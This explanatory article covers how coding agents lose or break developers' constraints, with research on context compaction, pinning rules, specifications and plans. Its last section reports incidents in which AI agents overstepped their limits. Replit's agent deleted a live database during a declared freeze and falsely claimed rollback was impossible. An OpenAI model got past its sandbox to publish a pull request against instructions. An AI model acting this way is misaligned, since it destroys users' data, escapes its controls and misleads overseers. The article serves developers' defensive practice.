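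Further tests on GLM-5.1 suggest that the missing rule caused the violations. The model obeyed the rules in a long context without compaction. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, but in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the local rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries but in 53% with summaries by DeepSeek-V4.

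The 30% depends heavily on the setup. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 broke rules in 59% of runs after compaction, while GLM-5.1 broke none. Chen also required very short summaries. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke them in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. Repeated compaction raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds.

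Every session also ended with a request for exactly what the rule prohibited. An agent that loses a rule doesn't always break it. In the shop, the agent could lose the rule about dependencies and still write the export with Python's own CSV module.

### What summaries of coding sessions leave out

Harness makers do ask for constraints in the compaction summary. The Codex CLI prompt, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), lists "constraints, or user preferences" among the things to include, along with progress and next steps. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Gemini CLI also has the model check the summary for missing critical information after writing it. This check could catch a dropped constraint if the model considers it critical.

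Constraints can be lost when a session is compacted, even if the compaction prompt asks for them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which agents in the OpenCode harness had to rebuild existing command-line programs without seeing the source code. The first message contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The compaction prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

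GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. This difference may explain part of the rise over time, because the GPT models compacted often and probably account for most of the later summaries. Salle and colleagues also made compaction more frequent than is normal for models with large contexts. Some agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the experiment can't show that losing the rules caused the cheating.

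A second analysis used 44 real Claude Code sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them. It lost only 6.2% of the feature requirements, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it needs to continue the task. If the summary omits a feature, the agent can often see it in the code, but the code won't show that the developer ruled out background jobs.

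*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much greater losses. The summaries in its main experiments kept about 17% of constraints, and no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints taken from real GitHub issues. Most of the models that wrote these summaries were small or open-weight, so the Claude Code sessions are probably a better guide to current coding agents. Compaction lost more constraints in longer contexts. In one set of sessions, about 90% survived at 10,000 tokens, but far fewer did at 100,000.

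### Compliance over several turns of coding

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested constraints over longer stretches of actual coding. The benchmark has 100 projects, each built over an average of seven turns. An instruction file sets rules for the whole project, and later messages add or replace others. At each turn, scripts and a judging agent checked about 13 constraints. The table shows four of the 11 models, all running in Claude Code.

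| Model | Constraints kept, turns 1–2 | Constraints kept, turns 9–10 | All kept, turns 1–2 | All kept, turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% | 4.5% | 0% |

The last two columns exaggerate the decline because the list of constraints grows from turn to turn. The share of individual constraints that the models followed is a better measure, and it fell for all 11 models.

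Some of that fall may have causes other than forgetting. A naming rule that covers every function gets harder to keep as the project grows, and one bad name from turn 2 could fail the same check again at turn 8. Only the longer projects reach turns 9 and 10. The scores also don't record whether a rule was still in the agent's context when the agent broke it.

Agents' compliance declined less for rules in the instruction file than for rules in the user's messages. Agents also had more trouble when a message replaced an earlier constraint than when it added a new one, perhaps because the old version was still in the conversation. A developer who changes the export from CSV to JSON halfway through should therefore say that the CSV instruction no longer applies.

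The comparison between the file and the messages isn't entirely fair, since the rules in the file never changed. In a smaller test on 30 projects, Wen and colleagues moved the same rules from the instruction file to the system prompt or the first message. Compliance was usually highest with the instruction file and about equal for the other two. Placement had made no measurable difference in the short Flask tasks, so the file's advantage may appear only in longer work.

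### Restating and pinning

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rule. Wang and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to suggest emails for deletion, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, the user told it to continue but didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the instruction was missing from the compaction summary. When the user restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in only 13 sessions.

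Restating the rule prevented more than half of the violations, but many still occurred. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam. A reminder may be too weak when the summary presents the prohibited action as the next step, so it is worth correcting the summary's description of the task too.

Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, and claims this restores compliance, but reports no experiment testing the claim. The interval is based on the point at which two models broke the bullet-point rule half the time, which isn't evidence that a rule about dependencies should be repeated on the same schedule.

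Pinning works better in the experiments. The harness stores the exact wording of a rule outside the conversation and inserts it again after every compaction, so the rule doesn't depend on the summary. In Chen's test, this cut violations from 30% to zero across all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It also didn't make the agents overcautious. In a separate test, they completed 99% of permitted requests with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary full context.

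Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the user's constraints and append them to each summary. This kept more than 90% of the constraints in all three kinds of session tested. Changing only the compaction prompt to ask for them helped less, and in long chats the summaries still kept fewer than 40%. But Chen and Wang both tested for specific, quotable rules, and a preference that a developer only implied would be harder to preserve this way.

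### What Claude Code reloads

Claude Code effectively pins some instructions already. The table follows Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, with two additions marked as such.

| Where the instruction is | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | Reloaded from disk |
| Rules that apply to all files | Reloaded from disk |
| Rules that apply only to certain files | Gone until the agent opens a matching file again |
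| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | Gone until the agent opens a file there again |
| Skills the agent has used | Reloaded, but shortened if they are long |
| First message (addition) | Only what the summary keeps |
| Later messages (addition) | Only what the summary keeps |

A sentence in the first message may therefore work as well as the same sentence in the main CLAUDE.md until the first compaction, but after that only the file is certain to supply the original wording. The file is also reloaded into a much shorter context, which should help with the first problem too, although nobody has measured the effect.

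Reloading can't fully explain why instruction files did best in Wen and colleagues' placement test. Claude Code also keeps the system prompt through compaction, yet rules there did no better than rules in the first message. The emphatic preamble that Claude Code puts before the file may have contributed.

A file's location affects whether its rules stay in context after compaction. Suppose the shop's developer writes "introduce no background jobs" in `shop/orders/CLAUDE.md`. After compaction, that rule reloads only when the agent opens another file in the orders folder, and the agent might set up a job queue elsewhere in the repository before then. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must persist to the main CLAUDE.md or, if the rule is limited to certain files, removing that limit.

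Saving the brief as an ordinary file in the repository does not ensure that the agent will reread it. Claude Code rereads up to five of the files the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. If nobody has changed the brief since the morning, Claude Code will probably reread five source files instead.

Hooks can help in unattended sessions. They are scripts that the harness runs automatically at certain points, such as after each edit, and they can add text to the context. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that compaction summarises text a hook added earlier along with everything else. A rule that a hook adds only at the start is therefore as vulnerable to compaction as one in the first message, while a hook that runs after each edit will supply the rule again.

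### Which lines of the brief to repeat

Once the agent has written code that fetches orders in batches, that code is itself a reminder of the export brief's memory goal. Nothing in the repository records the brief's two prohibitions or its priority statement, so those are the lines to repeat:

> The original brief still applies. Don't add new dependencies or background jobs. If you can't keep memory use low without breaking one of these rules, follow the rule and report how much extra memory that uses.

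Sending this is most useful right after a compaction, before the agent makes its next change. It also makes sense before a step where the rule is likely to matter, such as adding Excel support. Repeating it in every message would probably gain little, and a naming rule that the agent already follows throughout the code may not need repeating at all.

A developer can also run Claude Code's `/compact` command before the context fills up. The command accepts instructions about what to keep, so the developer can ask for the three lines word for word and then check whether the agent still has them. Starting a new session with the full brief is often simpler when one part of the work is finished and the next doesn't need the old conversation.

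Larger context windows make compaction less frequent. For the GPT models in Salle and colleagues' experiments, raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens cut compactions from 15–28 per run to two or fewer. But the model then has to keep following the brief as more text accumulates after it, so a developer who avoids compaction may still need to repeat the prohibitions.

If one request will keep the agent busy for hours, the developer may not be there to repeat the three lines, so the safest place for them is the main CLAUDE.md, under a heading that names the task. Someone has to delete them when the export is finished, because agents tend to follow outdated instructions too. If a harness doesn't document what it reloads after compaction, the developer can compact a test session and ask the agent to list its current rules without opening any files.

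## Writing a full specification before any code

A brief that exists only in the conversation can disappear when the harness summarises that conversation. Spec-driven development keeps the requirements in files instead. The developer and the agent produce a specification, a technical plan and a task list before the agent writes any code, and each document is an input to the next step. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all first committed in 2025 or later.

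### From requirements to code in Spec Kit and Kiro

GitHub's Spec Kit is a set of templates and commands that works with many coding agents. Kiro is Amazon's code editor with an agent built in. In both, the developer starts with a short description and the agent drafts the documents.

| Step | Spec Kit | Kiro | What the developer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground rules | A "constitution" of principles and quality gates | Optional "steering" files on the product, its structure and its technology | Whether each rule should apply to all work |
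| Requirements | `/specify` turns a prompt about what to build and why into a specification | `requirements.md`, with user stories and acceptance criteria | Whether this is the right feature, and what is missing |
| Design | `/plan` turns the developer's technical direction into an implementation plan | `design.md`, with the architecture, data models and error handling | Whether the design fits the existing code |
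| Tasks | `/tasks` breaks the plan into steps | `tasks.md`, with steps that the developer can track | Whether any step goes beyond the request |
| Code | The agent implements the tasks | The agent implements the tasks | The changes themselves |

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) advises developers to leave technical details out of the first prompt and save them for the plan. According to Plannotator's *GitHub Spec Kit*, the specification template covers edge cases, assumptions and measurable outcomes as well as user stories, which describe a feature from one user's point of view. The clarification and analysis steps are optional.

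Kiro puts a decision point between phases. If the requirements change after the design exists, the developer edits the requirements file and clicks Refine, and Kiro updates the design and tasks to match. Kiro's *Feature Specs* explains that developers who already have a technical design in mind can start from that instead.

Acceptance criteria describe behaviour that someone can test. Kiro writes them in EARS notation, which uses fixed sentence patterns such as "When X happens, the system shall do Y". Spec Kit's scenarios use Given–When–Then. An invented one for the order export might be:

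> Given a customer with no orders, when a member of staff exports that customer's orders, then the file contains only the header row.

The agent writes most of the specification, so having one doesn't stop the agent from guessing. If the developer never mentioned customers without orders, the agent has to decide what should happen to them. But the specification records that guess, so the developer can correct it before any code depends on it, provided someone reads the document.

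### The case for specifying first

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) argues that agents fill gaps in their instructions with assumptions and struggle to recognise that anything is missing. The specification is the one thing a developer can review before there is any code. Correcting "dates are in local time" takes a few seconds in a requirements file, but may take an afternoon once an export, its tests and another team's import program rely on it. Yanchuleff's *From chat to specs*, on Kiro's blog, describes the alternative, in which the agent starts coding immediately and the developer keeps interrupting with "actually, I meant".

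A file can also be shared. Agarwal and colleagues point out that teammates can't review intent that exists only in a chat session, and later agents can't read it. Sharing matters most when several agents write parts of the same program. *The Specification Gap* (2026) uses a job board as an example. Agents told to "add to the job_listings list" all know where the data is, but agents told to "publish positions" must each invent their own storage.

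Testable criteria also give the agent something to check its work against. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a project in which an agent refined a specification over 14 cycles, implemented it, and checked the code against it over 17 more. It fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program. This shows that an agent can find many defects this way, but not whether it would have missed more with a plain prompt and the same amount of checking.

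Some developers also find the resulting code easier to review. One quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) writes that "code that started from your own specification is a lot less effort to review." It matters that the specification is the developer's own, because someone who has only skimmed an agent's draft of it has much less to compare the code with.

### Böckeler's trial

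In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes trying both tools that September. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. In one story, "a developer" wanted a function to handle edge cases gracefully.

She asked Spec Kit to build a larger feature, a window summarising data from an existing dashboard. It created many Markdown files, which she found repetitive and tedious to check, and she writes that she would rather review code. She never finished the feature, and thinks she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time it took to run Spec Kit and review its output.

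The agent also departed from the documents. During planning, it took notes on classes that already existed in the project, but it later treated those notes as a new specification and generated duplicates. At other times it took an article of the constitution much too far. This fits the ANCHOR results, where agents seldom met all of about eight constraints, and a two-page specification can easily contain more than that.

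This was one experienced developer's trial of tools that have since changed. Plannotator's *Kiro Specs* describes a newer quick plan that produces the same documents without stopping between phases. This saves time on small changes but removes the pauses in which the developer was supposed to catch wrong assumptions. Böckeler often writes some form of specification herself before handing work to an agent, but she objects to using a fixed, elaborate workflow for tasks of every size.

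Agarwal and colleagues' broader study mostly supports her. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed online discussions and 266 active repositories. Practitioners used specifications selectively, mainly for new features. They reported that agents were more reliable but that planning and review took longer.

Participants agreed that specifications should capture intent, but many also included implementation details. Those details may help the agent today, but they go out of date as the code changes. Participants mostly described comparing the specification with the code when they finished a change, not afterwards.

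Böckeler distinguishes teams that discard the specification after the task from those that keep it for later maintenance, and finds that tool makers often leave the maintenance plan vague. A specification that is kept can become outdated, and agents often follow outdated instruction files even when the code contradicts them. Discarding it avoids that risk but loses the record of intent, which was one reason for writing it.

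### When people wrote the specification

Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier evaluations rarely went beyond their authors' own projects. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 72 people who had taken a course in requirements engineering. Each used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to build a small Python function that either suggested meeting times or checked whether resources could meet a set of requests. The task descriptions left many rules unstated. One group of 24 could start prompting immediately, while the other two groups had to fill in a template first.

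| Template | Tests failed, out of 33 | Error in predicting own score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 22.8 points too high |
| Goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints, assumptions | 19.7 | 5.7 points too high |
| Goal, inputs, outputs, functional requirements, constraints, invariants, prohibited behaviour, edge cases, tie-breaking rules | 11.4 | 22.2 points too low |

An invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as "no two meetings overlap". The longer template nearly halved the failures, while the shorter one made little difference. The groups differed significantly in a direct comparison (p < 0.001). But in a model that also accounted for the task, the longer template's advantage over no template was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205).

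The hidden tests probably favour the longer template. Onagh and Nayebi based them partly on "plausible domain rules" that the task never mentioned, and sorted them into categories such as invariants, edge cases and tie-breaking. The template included questions about the same categories. A developer who knows what the shop's accounting program accepts may need less prompting to write it down. Even with the longer template, only one of 24 people passed every test.

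Onagh and Nayebi also report that including invariants or prohibited behaviour in a specification was associated with 2.62 times the odds of passing a test, while including acceptance criteria was associated with 0.37 times the odds. Only the longer template asked for invariants and prohibitions, and only the shorter one asked for acceptance criteria, so these figures probably compare the two templates as a whole and are weak evidence about any single part.

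The researchers conclude that explicit specifications improve developers' judgement of generated code. But developers with the longest template doubted the code too much, by about as much as those with no template trusted it too much. Too much doubt is still the safer mistake, since a doubtful developer is more likely to test the code.

### When the agent worked from a shorter specification

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) tested what happens when parts of a specification are missing. Smékal wrote specifications for five real bugs using the Spec Kit template, with help from a language model, and then removed sections. The full versions were about a page long. An agent using the model Kimi K3 attempted the tasks 2,700 times across all versions and three levels of thinking effort.

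| Removed from the full specification | Change in cost | Change in number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the user story | +29.7%* | +16.4%* |
| Everything except requirements and success criteria | +26.4% | +16.0% |
| Acceptance scenarios | +11.6% | +7.0%* |
| Functional requirements | −2.4% | −0.6% |
| Edge cases | −2.6% | −1.4% |
| Success criteria | −5.4% | −1.6% |

The asterisks mark effects whose 90% interval excludes zero. Keeping only the user story raised the cost by 13% to 115%, depending on the bug. None of the cuts measurably changed the success rate, but this model fixed four of the five bugs in at least 98% of runs, which left little room for improvement.

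Most sections could be removed without any measurable loss, probably because they repeat each other. In Smékal's example, about a program that changes a number's data type by mistake, the user story, acceptance scenarios, functional requirements and success criteria all state that the type must stay the same. Böckeler criticized the same repetition in Spec Kit's output. The acceptance scenarios were the only section whose removal on its own clearly increased the number of steps, and in the example they included code that reproduced the bug. At low thinking effort, pasting in the failing test's output was cheaper than using any specification on four of the five bugs.

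The 30% saving is also worth only about 17 cents, because an average run at the highest thinking effort cost 56 cents. A developer who spends even a minute writing the extra sections to save on tokens has probably lost money. Preventing wrong results would be a better reason to write them, but these five bugs were too easy to show whether the extra sections do that.

The task detail in Smékal's specifications lowered cost, whereas generated instruction files raised it in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because every line of the specifications concerned the bug at hand, while many lines in a general file add extra work or don't apply to the task.

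Two other evaluations suggest where the extra detail helps. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of software package upgrades, compared five levels of detail on one series of upgrades. The largest improvement came from adding expectations and constraints to a bare problem statement. This raised the precision score much more than the share of tasks resolved, apparently because the added detail made it clearer where the change should stop and what to preserve.

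*Spec Kit Agents* (2026) reports that adding automatic checks of the repository to a workflow raised quality by 0.15 on a five-point scale, as judged by a language model. The workflow already used specifications, so the gain isn't evidence that the specifications themselves helped.

A specification can also include too many requirements. Dente and colleagues found that agents' pass rates fell when they had to build a prescribed architecture and database, so a design document should prescribe these only when the project needs them.

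### Where the 20% figure comes from

*CodeScout* (Suri, Li and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Amazon Web Services, appears to be the source of the claim that enriching a problem statement raises resolution rates by about 20%. It describes a program of the same name that reads a bug report, selects up to 15 relevant parts of the repository and analyses each one. The program then rewrites the report with steps to reproduce the bug, the expected behaviour, places to look and possible fixes.

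The abstract reports a 20% improvement and up to 27 more issues resolved. The detailed results for one harness, SWE-agent, are smaller.

| Model | Solved with original report | Solved with enriched report | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 114 | 125 | 9.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 194 | 209 | 7.7% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 183 | 207 | 13.1% |

These gains are relative. If each count is out of the benchmark's full 500 issues, they equal 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points. An increase of 27 issues would be a 20% gain only if the agent had solved about 135 before. None of these rows has that baseline, so the headline figure probably comes from one of the other two harnesses.

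A stronger model could help a weaker one much more. DeepSeek R1 solved 164 issues instead of 108 when Qwen3 Coder enriched the reports. But all three models solved 5 to 25 fewer issues when the agents were asked to enrich the report themselves while working on the issue.

Unlike most specifications, CodeScout's enriched reports also include an investigation of the code with suggestions for the fix. The experiment therefore suggests that a good investigation before the first edit can help, but it offers little support for writing longer requirements by hand.

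### Three lengths for the order export

The time a developer spends on a feature can be written as

$$\text{total} = W + R + pF,$$

where $W$ is the time spent writing instructions, $R$ is the time spent reviewing documents and code, $p$ is the chance of a wrong guess that needs correcting, and $F$ is the time it takes to correct it. Longer instructions increase $W$ and lower $p$. They can shorten the code review, but at some point the document itself takes longer to review than it saves.

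Developers usually think of the most important decisions first, so each additional paragraph of a specification tends to prevent fewer wrong guesses by the agent than the one before. The total time spent on writing, reviewing and correcting is lowest when another minute of writing and reviewing would save only a minute of expected correction.

Suppose the shop's developer can give the agent the original one-line request, that request plus the four-line brief, or a two-page specification. The specification also defines the column names, the date format, the response for an unknown customer and a dozen acceptance criteria. The numbers below are invented.

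| | One line | Four-line brief | Two-page specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1 min | 5 min | 40 min |
| Reviewing documents and code | 15 min | 12 min | 30 min |
| Chance of a wrong guess | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Total if a wrong guess takes 30 minutes to correct | 34 min | 23 min | 73 min |
| Total if it takes 10 hours | 376 min | 137 min | 130 min |

The 30-minute row might describe an export that only the developer's team uses. If a column is wrong, the agent fixes it and someone downloads the file again. The 10-hour row might describe an export that feeds the accounting program every night. By the time anyone notices an error, a month of entries needs correcting, and reverting the code doesn't correct them.

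The specification costs 53 minutes more than the brief to write and review, and lowers the chance of a wrong guess by 10 percentage points. It therefore pays off only when a wrong guess takes more than

$$\frac{70-17}{0.20-0.10} = 530 \text{ minutes}$$

to correct, or almost nine hours. The brief pays off against the single line once a wrong guess costs more than two and a half minutes. Other numbers would move these thresholds, but even fairly large changes to them would leave the brief ahead of the one-line request for most features. If the agent drafts the specification, writing takes less time and reviewing takes more, as Böckeler found.

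The developer can also reduce $F$ by making mistakes easier to undo. If the accounting team imports the first few files into a test system, an error in the format might take an hour to fix instead of ten, and the brief becomes the better choice again.

The specification can describe some parts of the feature at greater length than others. The permission check might deserve a paragraph with acceptance criteria because a leaked order history can't be taken back, and the file format might deserve one because another program depends on it. The agent can choose the names of internal functions.

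### Reviewing a plan before the first edit

A plan lets the developer see some of the agent's assumptions without writing a specification. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends using Claude Code's plan mode when requirements are unclear or the change will affect many files. This mode normally blocks edits until the developer approves the plan. The handbook says a plan should "reduce uncertainty before edits, not restate your request in longer form", and should list what the agent will leave out, which decisions remain open and how to test each result.

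Agents' plans tend to leave out constraints and validation, which a developer would most want to check. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' work with reference plans. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit and 64.5% of those about how to make the change, but only 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Codex and OpenCode showed the same pattern with lower scores. A developer reading a plan for the export should therefore look for missing constraints first. If the plan doesn't mention the permission check, the agent may not have considered it.

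The best measurement of a plan's effect comes from a system with no developer involved. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) stopped an agent just before its first edit to the source code. A separate model read the task and everything the agent had found, then wrote a plan for the repair. With the small model Qwen3-coder as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.2% to 65.0%.

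To see where the gain came from, they restarted 223 failed runs from shortly before the first edit, with different kinds of help.

| What the agent received | Failed runs it then solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 9 |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | 13 |
| A plan from its own model | 12 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 |

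A plan from the agent's own model barely helped, and a poor plan could do harm. In a separate comparison on 178 tasks that the agent had originally solved, 10 failed when it resumed without a plan and 26 failed when it resumed with plans from another small model. A plan's value seems to come from what the planner knows rather than from the planning step itself. A developer who knows the shop's code could presumably add useful knowledge too, but not by approving a plan without reading it.

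*SlopCodeBench* (2026) reports similar evidence on prompts that only tell the agent to plan before coding. With GPT-5.5, the instruction raised one of the benchmark's solve rates from 66.8% to 67.3% but lowered another from 28.1% to 24.0%, and results for two other GPT models were also mixed. Some developers save their agents' plans in the repository, but *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) describes it as an open question whether those files improve the work.

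In the runs Patel and colleagues recorded, agents made their first source edit at a median of 60% of the way through, after a long investigation. They found that a plan made before that point had too little evidence behind it, while one made after it required undoing the agent's own changes. This favours letting the agent explore before it proposes anything, as plan mode does.

### Asking the developer

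An agent can also ask about what it doesn't know. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of asking, using 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each report, leaving out important details. Some agents worked from the short version alone, while others had to question a simulated user, played by another language model that had the full report.

Asking questions significantly improved all six models' success rates, by up to 74% compared with working from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 reached 54% of its own. Asking also took extra work, increasing Sonnet 4's average run from 65 steps to 75.

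The models rarely asked questions unless the prompt required it. Even with encouragement, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could reliably tell a complete report from an incomplete one, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. Newer models may be better, but the agents in Ji and colleagues' 2026 experiment also often acted on vague requests and changed the wrong thing. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tries to improve this by training models to ask questions that affect the result and that the user can answer.

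Asking questions may be less useful in practice than it was with the simulated user, which answered immediately and accurately and had information about which files needed changing. A real developer may be in a meeting or may not have decided what the answer should be. If the developer hasn't decided, the question is still useful because it shows that someone has to.

For the order export, the developer could add one request to the four-line brief:

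> Before editing, read the order code and give me a short plan. List every decision my request leaves open and the choice you would make for each. Ask me about any choice that would be hard to change later.

The agent might reply that it will write dates as year-month-day and separate columns with commas. The developer can accept the date format and point out that the accounting program needs semicolons. Suppose reading and answering takes five minutes and lowers the chance of a wrong guess from 20% to 12%. If a mistake takes half an hour to correct, the total with the earlier numbers is about 26 minutes, slightly worse than the brief alone. If a mistake takes ten hours, the total is 94 minutes, well below both the brief alone and the two-page specification. On these assumptions, the plan is worth reading once a wrong guess would take more than about an hour to correct.

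## When agents break a stated prohibition

Plans and specifications reduce an agent's wrong guesses, but they help less when the agent breaks a prohibition the developer has already stated.

When an agent breaks a stated prohibition, there are three likely explanations. The instruction may have been ambiguous, so the agent thought its action was allowed. The agent may have lost the instruction, for example when its context was compacted. Or the instruction was clear and still in the context, but something else outweighed it, such as a habit from training, a competing instruction or the goal of the task. Better wording addresses the first cause, and restating or pinning the rule addresses the second, but neither is sure to stop an agent that overrides a clear rule still in its context.

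### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a platform whose agent builds and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had declared a "code and action freeze". Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It also ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

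Press accounts relied heavily on the agent's own explanation. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked in response to empty queries and had violated instructions not to proceed without approval. This explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account based on the conversation and may have no access to whatever produced the command. The agent's claim about the rollback was also wrong, and that was much easier to check.

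Ambiguity is the least likely of the three causes. An instruction to show every change first is hard to read as allowing the agent to delete a database unannounced, even if people can disagree about what a freeze covers. The agent could have lost the instructions or overridden them. NDTV describes the project as a 12-day experiment, long enough for early instructions to drop out of the context, but Fortune's report doesn't establish whether the freeze instruction was still in the context when the agent ran the command.

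The code freeze was only an instruction to the agent. On 20 July, Lemkin tried again to get the agent to freeze code changes and failed. An account in the AI Incident Database quotes him as concluding that there is "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund and a postmortem. The company also began separating development and production databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quotes him. It improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan without touching the code. Separating the databases helps because an agent without access to the production database can't delete it, whether it misread, forgot or ignored the freeze.

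### OpenAI's Slack-only instruction

The second incident involved a much newer model and a technical barrier as well as a written prohibition. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model attempted the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement.

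The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got past sandbox restrictions that should have blocked external access, and opened a public pull request. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it.

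The evidence suggests that the model overrode the instruction. "Only to Slack" is clear, and OpenAI reports that the model followed a competing instruction. The sandbox was a second sign that the upload wasn't allowed. Forgetting may have contributed, since OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, but it doesn't link that weakness to this incident.

Xu and Wu's account of outdated instruction files implies the opposite result, since the model presumably found the benchmark's instructions while working. A priority statement might have helped, such as "Post only to Slack, even though the benchmark asks for a pull request." It is worth including because it is only a clause long. But nobody has tested it on a model this persistent, and a model that works its way past a sandbox may also ignore a priority statement.

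OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions on long runs and made the model's actions easier for users to see. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user.

OpenAI replayed earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more unwanted actions than before. It rated all the missed actions as low severity, which seems too lenient for one of them. In that case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

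### What the 73.68% figure measures

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass narrowed these to 16,118. In the most common kind, at 38.33%, the agent violated a developer's constraint. The model attributed 73.68% of these violations to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received.

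This suggests, but does not prove, that agents mostly override rules they still have. The category is for cases that fit no more specific cause, and saying that an agent received a clear rule and failed to follow it comes close to restating that it broke the rule. The model's labels for causes matched the researchers' agreed labels in 72% of a sample of 100 episodes, and the two researchers had agreed with each other in only 65%. A chat log may also not show what the harness had dropped from the context, so the category could include some cases where the agent no longer had the instruction.

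The more specific causes are less common. Ambiguous or incomplete instructions caused 15.36% of all episodes, including those that weren't constraint violations, and lost context caused 4.30%. In 4.91% of constraint violations, the agent followed its default practice instead of an explicit preference. In one, the agent added checks for edge cases to a script that the developer wanted to keep minimal.

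The main category, violation of an explicit constraint, can apply loosely. In one published example, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes to the cloud configuration destroyed existing user data. The agent then made changes that would have deleted the user accounts again. Tang and colleagues put this example in the explicit category, although they say the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss became visible. A line in the brief about preserving user accounts might have prevented the first deletion.

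The percentages are also shares of complaints. Tang and colleagues did not count the constraints that agents kept, so the study can't show how often agents break them. Constraint violations made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell. Agents may therefore have broken fewer rules even as rule-breaking made up more of developers' complaints.

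In most episodes of all kinds (90.50%), the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. But among problems whose resolution was visible in the log, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 2.99% of cases. In 91.49%, the developer had to push back first, which works only while someone is watching the session.

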